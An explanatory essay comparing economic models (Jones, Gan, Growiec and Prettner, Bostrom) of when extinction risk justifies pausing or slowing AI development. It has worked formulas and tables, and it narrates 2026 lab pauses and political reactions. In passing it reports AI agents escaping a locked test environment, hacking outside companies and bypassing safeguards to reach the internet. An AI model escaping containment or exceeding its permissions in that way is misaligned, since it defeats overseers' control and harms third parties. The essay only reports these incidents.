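# Does the risk of human extinction make it economically rational to delay AI development?

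## What is being weighed when AI development is delayed?

Advanced artificial intelligence could make people much richer and cure many of their diseases. Some of the researchers who build it also think it could kill everyone. A precautionary delay is a pause or slowdown in developing advanced AI, or a postponement of its deployment, meant to lower the chance of such a catastrophe. Delay slows income growth for a time and postpones new treatments, so some people die whom earlier treatment would have saved. Economists and philosophers have asked how much a delay must reduce the risk of human extinction to justify these losses.

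In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) studies the question with two small mathematical models. He writes that AI might raise living standards more than electricity did and might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that these possibilities probably go together because an AI that could multiply incomes is also the kind most likely to threaten human survival. Someone who expects only modest AI therefore has little reason to fear either rapid development or delay. The decision is hard when the potential benefit and the danger are both large.

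### Pauses, slower paces, postponed deployment and bans

"Delay" can mean several policies, and an argument for one of them may fail for another.

A pause in training stops work on more capable models while existing models still serve customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper on how to pace AI laboratories, distinguishes two kinds of pause. In one, the laboratory uses all its computing power ("compute") to serve customers. In the other, it moves the compute it had used for capability research into safety research. Both look like a pause from outside, but only the second produces safety research inside the laboratory.

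A slower pace lets training continue under a limit. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose proposals Gan analyses, has suggested several such limits. One would require a laboratory to use minimum shares of its compute for serving customers and for safety research that it publishes. In the group's example, these shares are 70 and 25 percent, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Another would require laboratories to use older models, nine months behind in the example, for their own AI research. A third would cap the existential risk from each company at perhaps 1 percent per month, as judged by outside assessors.

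Postponing deployment delays a model's release without restricting its training. Governments can impose this delay too. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that US export controls took two Anthropic models out of service for several weeks in 2026, and that OpenAI had to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Delaying release does not prevent harm from a model that is dangerous inside the laboratory. One of the two OpenAI models that broke out of an internal test in July 2026 was a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

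A permanent ban means that nobody ever builds the technology. Some proposals fall between a pause and a permanent ban. For example, an open statement from October 2025 called for prohibiting superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

Jones's models are closest to the ban. In the first, society chooses how long to run a risky AI before stopping for good. In the second, society adopts the AI at once or never. The second model gives a risk cut-off, the highest one-off extinction risk at which going ahead still has higher expected welfare than never going ahead. If the risk is below the cut-off, adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, but not necessarily better than adopting it in two years. Jones says in closing that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further before applying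 calculations like his. Gan models pauses and slower development directly, but does not weigh them against human lives.

### Who asked for delay in 2026, and who refused

Most prominent calls for delay in 2026 were for slower AI development, or for a way to slow it later. In June, the AI company Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development, loosely modeled on arms-control treaties, according to Scientific American. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

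A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that the world may need "the option to buy time" (reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for it. Their reason was that competition puts each company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. The letter did not ask any company to slow down at that time, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

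More direct requests came in September. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to pace development together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked companies to improve their models more slowly, though not to halt training. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then coordinating among democracies, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He wrote that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Current models are strong enough for this, and he now believes that "even an extra year or two" of alignment work (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Later that month,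 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed safeguards and reached the internet.

President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development. He told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated, that "whoever wins AI, wins", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium because he said China would overtake the United States. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that David Sacks, a presidential adviser, told the laboratories to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering" about AI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*. The American objections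 include two different claims, that the danger is small and that a rival would not wait. The second could be true even if the danger were large.

The Democrats won the midterm elections decisively in November. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reports that investors sold AI shares because they expected tighter rules, though one executive in the article expected data centres already under construction to keep model upgrades on track through 2028. A bill to halt the construction of new data centres, introduced in June, was still in committee.

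On November 30 Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The aim is to improve security and alignment, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Amodei called this step experimental, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research will continue and make up some of the lost time, and that the company may extend the delay in January. Also on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence.

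Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but in the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The six-week delay is also much shorter than the extra year or two he had written about in September. Arguments about whether "delay" is rational can easily go wrong when one side means weeks and the other means decades.

### Expected welfare and hazard rates

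To compare a safe but slower future with a faster one that may end in disaster, economists use expected welfare: they multiply the welfare of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Jones sets the welfare of being dead at zero. If p is the extinction risk and V is the value of the future when AI goes well, then going ahead has an expected welfare of

(1 − p) × V.

This way of counting treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases. Jones concedes that many people feel extinction is worse, and anyone who agrees will accept less risk than his models allow.

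The risk may come all at once or build up over time. For the second case economists use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate δ, the probability of surviving T years is

S(T) = e^(−δT).

With an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, humanity's chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or about 67 percent. This is higher than the 60 percent you would get by subtracting 1 percentage point for each year, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then. At 2 percent a year, the chance of survival drops to about 45 percent.

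The same arithmetic works for monthly hazards, and it can also convert a probability of catastrophe back into a hazard. Gan gives the example of a 1 percent monthly hazard, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and so gives an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project gives a worked figure of 75 percent for a full-speed run of a year and a half to AI that outdoes top human experts at nearly everything. That corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39, or nearly 8 percent a month on average, which is far above a ceiling of 1 percent a month. The 75 percent is a judgment rather than a measurement.

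### What a year of life is worth

Gan's calculations also show why probabilities are not enough to judge a policy. In his scenario, one policy that puts spare compute into safety research leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Deciding whether that is worthwhile requires a common unit for income and lives, and Gan does not convert one figure into the other.

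Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay, or accept, for small changes in their risk of death. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This value applies to small risks spread over many people and is not the sum a particular person would accept in exchange for certain death. It is much less certain whether it still applies to a risk of 10 or 30 percent that everyone would share.

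Jones takes $10 million as typical for an American aged 40 with perhaps 40 years left, which comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption per person is about $40,000. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption, and this ratio is the value of a life-year in his models. In symbols,

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

where c is yearly consumption, u(c) is the wellbeing it brings, and u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more dollar. Dividing by u′(c) turns wellbeing into dollars, and dividing by c turns dollars into years of consumption. The ratio exceeds one because the first dollars a person spends, on food and shelter, matter far more than the last ones. Someone who faces a 1 percent chance of losing a year of life faces an expected loss of $2,500, or about 6 percent of a year's consumption.

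The curvature of utility, γ, measures how quickly extra dollars lose value as a person gets richer. Jones told a Stanford interviewer in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* that a thousand dollars is worth a lot to a poor person and less to a rich one. Suppose one person lives on $2,000 a year, another lives on $200,000, and each receives $1,000. If γ = 1 (log utility), equal percentage gains count equally, and the money does the poorer person about 80 times as much good. If γ = 2, it does about 6,700 times as much.

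The rich person in this example could also be the same person after decades of AI-driven growth. When γ is above 1, wellbeing from consumption has an upper limit, so each doubling of income adds less than the one before, while life itself becomes more valuable. In Jones's first model, raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable chance of extinction from one in three to one in 25.

### When a delay breaks even

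Let p₀ be the extinction risk if AI arrives on schedule and p₁ the risk after a delay. Let V be the value of the future if AI arrives on schedule and goes well, and let C be the growth, health and lives that people forgo while they wait, measured in the same units. The delay pays if

(p₀ − p₁) × V > C.

For delay to be economically rational, the fall in extinction risk times the value of the future must exceed the loss from waiting. This condition slightly overstates the loss, because people miss the benefits of earlier AI only if the AI would have gone well. If it was going to kill them anyway, the delay gives them some extra years of life.

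Jones's inputs allow a rough calculation that he does not make himself. It assumes that people have 40 years left to live, that AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, and that a year of life is worth six years of today's consumption. It leaves out discounting, better medicine and future generations. With log utility, V is about 320 years of today's consumption per person, and delaying AI by one year loses about 3.2 years of consumption. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by at least one percentage point. With γ = 2, the loss falls to about 0.8 years and V to about 270, so a reduction of 0.3 percentage points is enough. Including any of the omitted factors could change these figures substantially.

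A permanent ban is a special case of the same comparison. It eliminates AI extinction risk but gives up the whole difference between V and V₀, the value of a future without advanced AI. The ban is better if p₀ exceeds 1 − V₀/V, which is Jones's risk cut-off. If successful AI would make the future 25 percent more valuable, the cut-off is 20 percent.

The case for a temporary delay depends more on how much waiting would reduce the risk p₀ than on how large p₀ is. A 30 percent risk that waiting cannot reduce gives almost no reason to wait two years, though it may be a reason never to start. A 3 percent risk that two years of research would halve can be a strong reason to wait. This is why Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and why Gan insists that extra time is valuable only if safety research uses it to improve protection.

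To apply the comparison, a decision-maker needs the following quantities, which the later questions take one by one:

- the extra growth that AI would bring, and the curvature that determines how much this growth is worth;
- the fall in background mortality, the yearly chance of dying of ordinary causes, that successful AI would bring;
- the safety progress rate, or how fast extinction risk falls with each year of waiting;
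- the rate at which later welfare counts for less, and whether people who do not yet exist count at all;
- the value of keeping a choice open while there is still something to learn;
- the extinction risk itself, on which experts disagree widely;
- the share of possible disasters from which humanity could recover;
- the behaviour of rivals who do not wait, and the dangers that continue or grow during the delay.

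## How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

In the version of *The AI Dilemma* published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, Jones (2024) first considers an AI whose only benefit is faster consumption growth and whose only danger is human extinction. He later adds longer lives as a second benefit, which changes the answer a great deal.

In his first model, society chooses how long to use AI. In his second, it makes a single choice between adopting AI and never adopting it. We can call these the running-time model and the one-off model.

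### How long to run a dangerous AI

While AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and humanity faces an extinction hazard of δ a year. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Society then switches AI off and stays at that level of consumption. To keep the algebra short, Jones treats all the growth and danger as happening at once, so T measures how much AI society uses rather than calendar time.

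A social planner, the imaginary decision-maker who maximises everyone's expected welfare, chooses T to make

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

as large as possible. Population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they do not affect the choice.

Now consider one more year of AI. It raises consumption by g × c, which adds g × c × u′(c) to wellbeing. It also carries a chance δ of losing all wellbeing, u(c). The extra year is worthwhile as long as

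g × c × u′(c) > δ × u(c).

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives

g/δ > u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = v(c).

Society should run AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, where g is the annual growth in consumption from AI and δ is the annual risk of extinction. If AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, society should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, up from about 6 today.

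How quickly it climbs from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature of utility. Jones uses a standard family of utility functions,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

with ū + ln c in the log case. He sets the constant ū so that a life-year is worth 6 at today's American consumption, which he counts as 1. For growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, the results are as follows.

| Curvature γ | Value of a life-year at consumption c | Consumption when AI stops | Years of AI | Extinction risk accepted |
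|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 6 + ln c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, the value of a life-year rises slowly with consumption, reaching 10 only after consumption grows 55-fold. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, the value of a life-year rises linearly with consumption and reaches 10 after consumption grows by 57 percent.

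If growth g is 10 percent a year and the hazard δ is 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the planner should stop at once, whatever γ is. The same holds for any hazard above about 1.7 percent, which is 10 percent divided by 6.

A planner with log utility would run AI for 40 years at one hazard rate and not at all at another, and Jones describes both rates as "completely made up". Solving his rule for other values shows how much the results depend on them. With log utility, a safer AI can lead to more total risk because the planner would run it for so much longer. At a hazard of half a percent a year, the planner would run it for 140 years and accept a 50 percent chance of extinction. As the hazard approaches zero, the accepted risk approaches 63 percent. With more sharply curved utility, the accepted risk never exceeds about 5.4 percent for γ = 2 or 2.9 percent for γ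 = 3, whatever the hazard and growth rates. The invented rates therefore strongly affect the log result, but they hardly affect the finding that a planner with more sharply curved utility should take only small risks.

### Adopt it now or never

The one-off model avoids the yearly hazard rate and does not need the running-time model's artificial off switch. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year if nothing goes wrong, but carries a small one-time chance of killing everyone. Jones asks how large a chance you would take, and calls this "the Oppenheimer Question", after the physicist who led the building of the first atomic bomb.

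The answer is the risk cut-off, 1 − V₀/V. To calculate the value of the future without AI (V₀) and with successful AI (V), Jones adds up wellbeing over all future years and gives later years less weight, using an effective discount rate R. When γ is above 1, the value per person of a future with growth rate g is

V = ū/R − 1/(γ − 1) × 1/(R + (γ − 1)g).

The constant ū is also the highest wellbeing that consumption can bring, so ū/R is the value of a future in which everyone enjoys that maximum from the first day. The other term is the shortfall from that value, which faster growth reduces.

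Jones assumes 2 percent growth without AI and sets R at 2 percent. When γ = 2, ū is 7, so the best conceivable future is worth 7/0.02 = 350 years of today's consumption. A future with 2 percent growth falls short of that by 1/0.04 = 25, so V₀ is 325. With 10 percent growth the shortfall is 1/0.12, or about 8.3, so V is 341.7. The faster growth is worth the risk only if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

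| Curvature γ | Highest possible wellbeing (today = 6) | Cut-off, 10% growth | Cut-off, infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 35.0% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The cut-offs for γ near 1 and γ = 2 are close to the acceptable risks in the running-time model at a 1 percent hazard, though the two models have quite different structures.

### Why infinite income buys so little

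The last column of the table describes a singularity, in which growth is so explosive that everyone becomes infinitely rich at once. With γ = 2, even infinite wealth raises the cut-off only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent.

The reason is that an average American already has 6 of a possible 7 units of wellbeing. Infinite wealth adds one unit, while extinction takes away six. Even if the economy would otherwise never grow again, nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death for it, or about 14 percent. Ordinary growth would also supply part of the missing unit in time, without any risk from AI. Jones's formula for the singularity cut-off is the product of these two considerations:

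1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × R/(R + (γ − 1)g₀).

Here g₀ is growth without AI. With γ = 2, the first fraction is one seventh and the second is one half, which gives 7.1 percent. Jones explains the intuition in his slides: "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone." Rich people need more years of life to enjoy what they have.

In an interview with Stanford GSB Insights (2024), Jones said that growth of 10 percent a year "would be just as good as a singularity". That is nearly true when γ is 2, since 10 percent growth is worth 341.7 and a singularity 350. Near log utility, however, the singularity is worth much more, and the cut-off for extinction risk rises from 35 percent with 10 percent growth to 93 percent with a singularity. With log utility or anything less curved, wellbeing has no upper limit, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption.

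An upper limit on wellbeing also limits how much we can lose by delaying AI. If γ is 2 and growth is the only benefit, everything AI would ever add is 4.9 percent of the value of the future. A delay that lowers extinction risk by five percentage points is then worthwhile however long it lasts. With log utility, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 36 points to be worthwhile regardless of its length.

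Society might also face more than one such gamble. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) asks what would happen if it applied these cut-offs each time. Under Jones's formula with γ = 2, the cut-off falls to 2.4 percent once consumption has doubled and 1.2 percent once it has doubled again, which is fast enough to give humanity a good chance of surviving all the gambles. With log utility, the first doubling lowers the cut-off only from about 36 to 34 percent, and three gambles of that size would leave humanity with a chance of survival below one in three.

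### A much stricter answer from a similar model

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask the same question and get answers that differ from Jones's by factors of up to several thousand. They compare an economy in which human decisions hold growth to 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI takes over the important decisions and growth speeds up. They expect a fully automated economy to grow about as fast as computing power has historically grown, which is 20 to 30 percent a year.

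In their preferred case, with 30 percent annual growth, a 3 percent discount rate and γ = 1.5, a planner would tolerate an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. The limit is 45 percent with log utility and about 0.001 percent with γ = 2. When wellbeing has an upper limit, faster growth barely raises the tolerated risk. With γ = 1.5, for example, increasing growth from 5 to 40 percent a year raises it only from 0.1 to 0.3 percent.

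They also consider an AI that is safe at first and kills everyone later. With γ = 1.5, a planner would prefer this future to ordinary growth only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. With log utility, 42 years would be enough. If the hazard instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner in their preferred case would never choose AI.

Most of the gap between Growiec and Prettner's results and Jones's comes from one choice, the level of consumption at which life is worth no more than death. Growiec and Prettner set it at a minimum level of consumption. The risks they report are consistent with people today consuming about 47,000 times that minimum, as they would if the minimum were a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption with log utility, 432 with γ = 1.5 and 47,000 with γ = 2. The middle figure comes to roughly $20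 million, compared with the $250,000 that Jones derives from what Americans pay for safety.

If a life-year is worth 6 years of consumption, as in Jones's calibration, and everything else in Growiec and Prettner's model stays the same, the planner would tolerate an extinction risk of about 59 percent with log utility, 16 percent with γ = 1.5 and 8 percent with γ = 2. The planner still tolerates much less risk when utility is more curved, but the 0.28 percent figure no longer holds. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would reject AI unless it were almost completely safe. That conclusion holds only if life is valued far more highly than people value it in their own choices about risk.

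Another of their results does not depend on sharply curved utility. With log utility, the planner who would accept a 45 percent risk for growth would also permanently give up 87.5 percent of consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. These attitudes are consistent because, in an economy that grows by 30 percent a year, losing 87.5 percent of consumption sets someone back only about seven years. The same planner would therefore rather wait seven years for a safe AI than take a 10 percent risk now.

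### How curved is utility?

Jones's cut-off falls from 35 to 4.9 percent as γ rises from about 1 to 2, so the evidence on γ matters more than almost anything else in these models. Growiec and Prettner cite studies by Hall, Chetty and Guvenen as evidence that the most realistic values are 1 or higher, and they treat 1.5 as empirically reasonable. Harsimony also puts measured γ at around 1.5, but gives no source. Jones reports no results for 1.5, but his formulas give a cut-off of about 10 percent, or 17 percent for infinite consumption. In the running-time model with a 1 percent hazard, the planner would run AI for eight years and accept a risk of 8 percent. These limits are stricter than the well-known one in three, but they would still allow a risk that many people would find appalling.

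Jones prefers γ above 1 because he finds it "unappealing" that a planner with log utility (γ = 1) would risk almost certain annihilation for infinite consumption. He also notes that much of economics already uses values above 1. His objection to log utility is reasonable, but it does not help anyone choose between 1.2 and 3, and it concerns infinite consumption, which, as Growiec and Prettner point out, is physically impossible.

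γ is also hard to interpret because, in these utility functions, this single number describes how quickly extra consumption loses value, how much people dislike risk, and how willing they are to trade consumption now for consumption later. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their model cannot separate the last two. A study that measures one of these well may be little help in estimating another.

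It is also unclear whose attitude to risk should count. Growiec and Prettner cite evolutionary research suggesting that people should be more averse to a risk that strikes everyone at once than to an equal risk that strikes individuals separately. They also suggest that the heads of AI companies may be less risk-averse than most people, given their past business successes. In his slides, Jones raises the same possibility about entrepreneurs. If so, log utility might help explain why the companies continue developing AI, but it would not justify their choosing the gamble for everyone else.

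The best data on what people will pay to avoid death come from small risks, so they cannot establish how much extinction risk faster growth is worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the usual value of a statistical life to calculate that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. At the same rate, avoiding a 35 percent risk would be worth $3.5 million, which hardly anyone could pay. For large risks, economists have to assume a utility function. The table below shows, for each of Jones's three functions, how much more a person would have to consume, for life, to accept a single risk of death.

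| Risk of death | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% more | 6% more | 7% more |
| 5% | 37% more | 46% more | 65% more |
| 10% | 95% more | 200% more | no amount |
| 15% | 188% more | no amount | no amount |

At a risk of 1 percent, the three functions give almost the same answer, and researchers could not distinguish them using real data. At 10 percent, someone with one of these functions would want roughly twice their present income to accept the risk, while someone with another would refuse any amount.

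A more promising test is to compare people with different incomes. Someone who is 10 percent richer should put about a 12 percent higher dollar value on a year of life with log utility, and about 23 percent higher with γ = 2. If spending on safety rises more slowly with income than γ = 2 implies, then γ = 2 is too high and Jones's stricter cut-offs are too low.

### Rich and poor face the same gamble

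Because of the same relationship, people who agree about the danger will still disagree about the gamble. Jones observes that poor people should be more willing to take it, because extra consumption would do them more good. With γ = 2, his formula gives a cut-off of 10 percent for someone who lives on $20,000 a year and 2.4 percent for someone who lives on $80,000. With log utility, the two cut-offs would hardly differ. But nobody can take this gamble alone, so the person with $80,000 also faces whatever risk society accepts.

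The more curved utility functions give implausible results for the very poor. With γ = 2, wellbeing falls to zero at one seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and life below that level is worse than death in the model. The threshold is about $11,000 with γ = 3 and still $2,500 with γ = 1.5. Jones notes that American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries, which puts consumption there at about $800 a year. The functions therefore wrongly imply that people there would be better off dead. They fit rich countries, but economists cannot simply extend them to the whole world. Log utility avoids the problem because its zero point is about $100 a year.

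The case for the poor also assumes that AI would raise everyone's consumption by the same percentage. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports a survey of economists and AI experts. They expected that if AI progressed extremely rapidly by 2030, then by 2050 the richest tenth of Americans would hold 80 percent of wealth, the highest share since 1939, and there would be roughly 10 million fewer jobs. If most of the gains go to people who already have a lot, total wellbeing rises less, and the acceptable risk is lower than Jones's averages suggest.

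### How much growth would AI add?

Jones chose 10 percent growth to be deliberately generous to AI. The survey respondents predicted that, even with extremely rapid AI progress, American output would grow by only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, compared with 2.4 percent in 2025. Using 3.5 percent instead of 10 percent in Jones's one-off model lowers the cut-off to about 10 percent with log utility, 2.1 percent with γ = 2 and 0.9 percent with γ = 3. Even these cut-offs are generous to AI, because total output also grows with the population, so consumption per person would grow more slowly. The respondents may be wrong, but their forecast and Growiec and Prettner's 30 percent, which is almost nine times as high, cannot both be good.

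The acceptable risk depends on how much growth AI adds, and therefore on how fast the economy would grow without it. In the one-off model, if the economy would otherwise not grow at all, the cut-off risk at 10 percent growth would be 12 percent instead of 4.9 with γ = 2, and 7 percent instead of 1.9 with γ = 3. The running-time model assumes that growth stops once AI is switched off, which makes AI look better than it should. Tom Houlden corrects this in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper. He allows 2 percent growth after the switch-off and lets the danger build up over time. In one of his cases the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer starts AI at all. The correction makes little difference where AI growth is fastest, because 2 percent a year is small by comparison.

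The danger from AI may also come before the growth. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that economic growth depends on many linked tasks, and that the ones AI cannot yet do hold back the rest. Computers invert matrices very quickly, for example, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth will therefore accelerate only when AI can do the vast majority of these tasks. Serious harm may require much less, because someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In that case, society would face the danger for years before growth came close to 10 percent. At 3.5 percent growth, the rule in Jones's running-time model permits AI only if the extinction hazard is below about 0.6 percent a year.

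## Does the answer change if AI could lengthen lives?

When γ is 2 or 3, people who already live comfortably should accept very little extinction risk for more income. Longer life is a different kind of benefit because it gives people more of what extinction takes away. Jones adds it to his one-off model by assuming that successful AI halves background mortality (the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes) from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10 percent growth as before, the risk cut-off rises from 4.9 to 29 percent for γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent for γ = 3.

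### Why health gains escape diminishing returns

Jones explains that extinction risk and lower mortality are "in the same units". Unlike an extra dollar, an extra year of life is worth no less to the rich, because it still brings them a full year of wellbeing.

A steady yearly wellbeing of u is worth u/R in total, where R is the effective discount rate. R includes background mortality, so halving mortality lowers R from 2 to 1.5 percent and raises this total by a third. A 25 percent chance of extinction multiplies the higher total by three quarters, which returns it to its original value. Since u appears on both sides of the comparison, it cancels, and neither income nor γ affects this part of the answer.

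The table separates the two benefits. Its third column applies Jones's formula to a case he does not report, in which AI lengthens lives but growth stays at 2 percent.

| Curvature γ | Cut-off, faster growth only | Cut-off, longer lives only | Cut-off, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

With sharply curved utility, almost the whole case for taking the risk rests on medical gains, and even small gains matter. If AI cut mortality by only a tenth, to 0.9 percent a year, the cut-off for γ = 2 would double to 9.7 percent.

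Jones assumes the fall in mortality rather than estimating it. He reasons that an AI able to raise growth to 10 percent would surely produce medical innovations too. His model treats a death in a catastrophe like any other death, so if AI adds half a percentage point to the yearly risk of extinction and takes half a point off yearly mortality from other causes, each person's risk of dying stays the same.

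### Launch now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom centres his argument on length of life. He takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, and leaves the impersonal view for later work. In his simplest model, humanity launches superintelligence either immediately or never.

Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. This is roughly world life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age, a little over 30. With it, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if

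(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any extinction risk p below 97 percent.

To allow for changes in the quality of life, write m0 and m1 for background mortality before and after successful AI, and q0 and q1 for the quality of a year of life before and after. With a constant yearly chance of death m, life expectancy is 1/m, so expected life weighted by quality is q/m. Launching is better if (1 − p) × q1/m1 exceeds q0/m0, which gives a risk cut-off of

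1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

Bostrom also works out a modest case in which AI adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself proves untreatable.

| Quality of life after AI | Cut-off if 60 years remain | Cut-off if 1,400 years remain |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 33.3% | 97.1% |
| Twice as good | 66.7% | 98.6% |
| Ten times as good | 93.3% | 99.7% |

Bostrom later wrote that he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", but a far smaller number still gives high cut-offs. AI would have to add only 4.4 years to the average life to make up for a 10 percent risk of extinction, and only five months to make up for a 1 percent risk.

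Bostrom's cut-off of 97 percent is much higher than Jones's 25 to 30 percent, although both measure gains and losses in years of life. Jones assumes a much smaller medical gain, and he discounts the future. Discounting makes centuries of extra life worth much less, so Bostrom's cut-off falls to 69 percent if people discount their own later years by 1 percent a year, and to 44 percent if they discount them by 3 percent.

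In the comments on the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted to the forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable" based on this model. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise. In his models that allow a choice of date, a short wait is often best.

### Surgery, and 170,000 deaths a day

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on superintelligence, argue that everyone will die if anyone builds it. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody does. He compares building it to surgery for advanced heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette as other writers have, because people who refuse the gamble will die anyway. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of a fatal attack each day. The operation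 is much more dangerous on the day, but it brings many years of better health if it works. Whether to have it, and when, depends on the patient's attitude to risk and on whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

He puts current deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, without giving a source. That is about 62 million a year, or nearly 0.8 percent of some 8 billion people. Nearly 6 million people would still die each year if everyone had the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old, so a one-year delay would lead to at most about 56 million deaths that AI could have prevented, or 0.7 percent of the people now alive. The number would be lower in practice because new treatments take time to reach patients, and there would be no cures if AI killed everyone. If we count only people now alive, waiting a year is worthwhile when it lowers extinction risk by at least 0.7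 percentage points.

Bostrom's model overstates the deaths during a short delay. It turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 2.5 percent risk of death each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. That is more than three times the number implied by his own figure for daily deaths, because most people face a low risk now and a high one in old age. The simplification doesn't affect the 97 percent cut-off, which depends only on life expectancy.

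These comparisons treat a death that AI causes and a death that earlier AI would have prevented as equally bad. Maximizing expected welfare requires this, but many people would hold a company that kills someone more responsible than a regulator whose caution postpones a cure. In their view, a delay can be justified even when it causes somewhat more deaths than it prevents.

### The old, the sick and the poor

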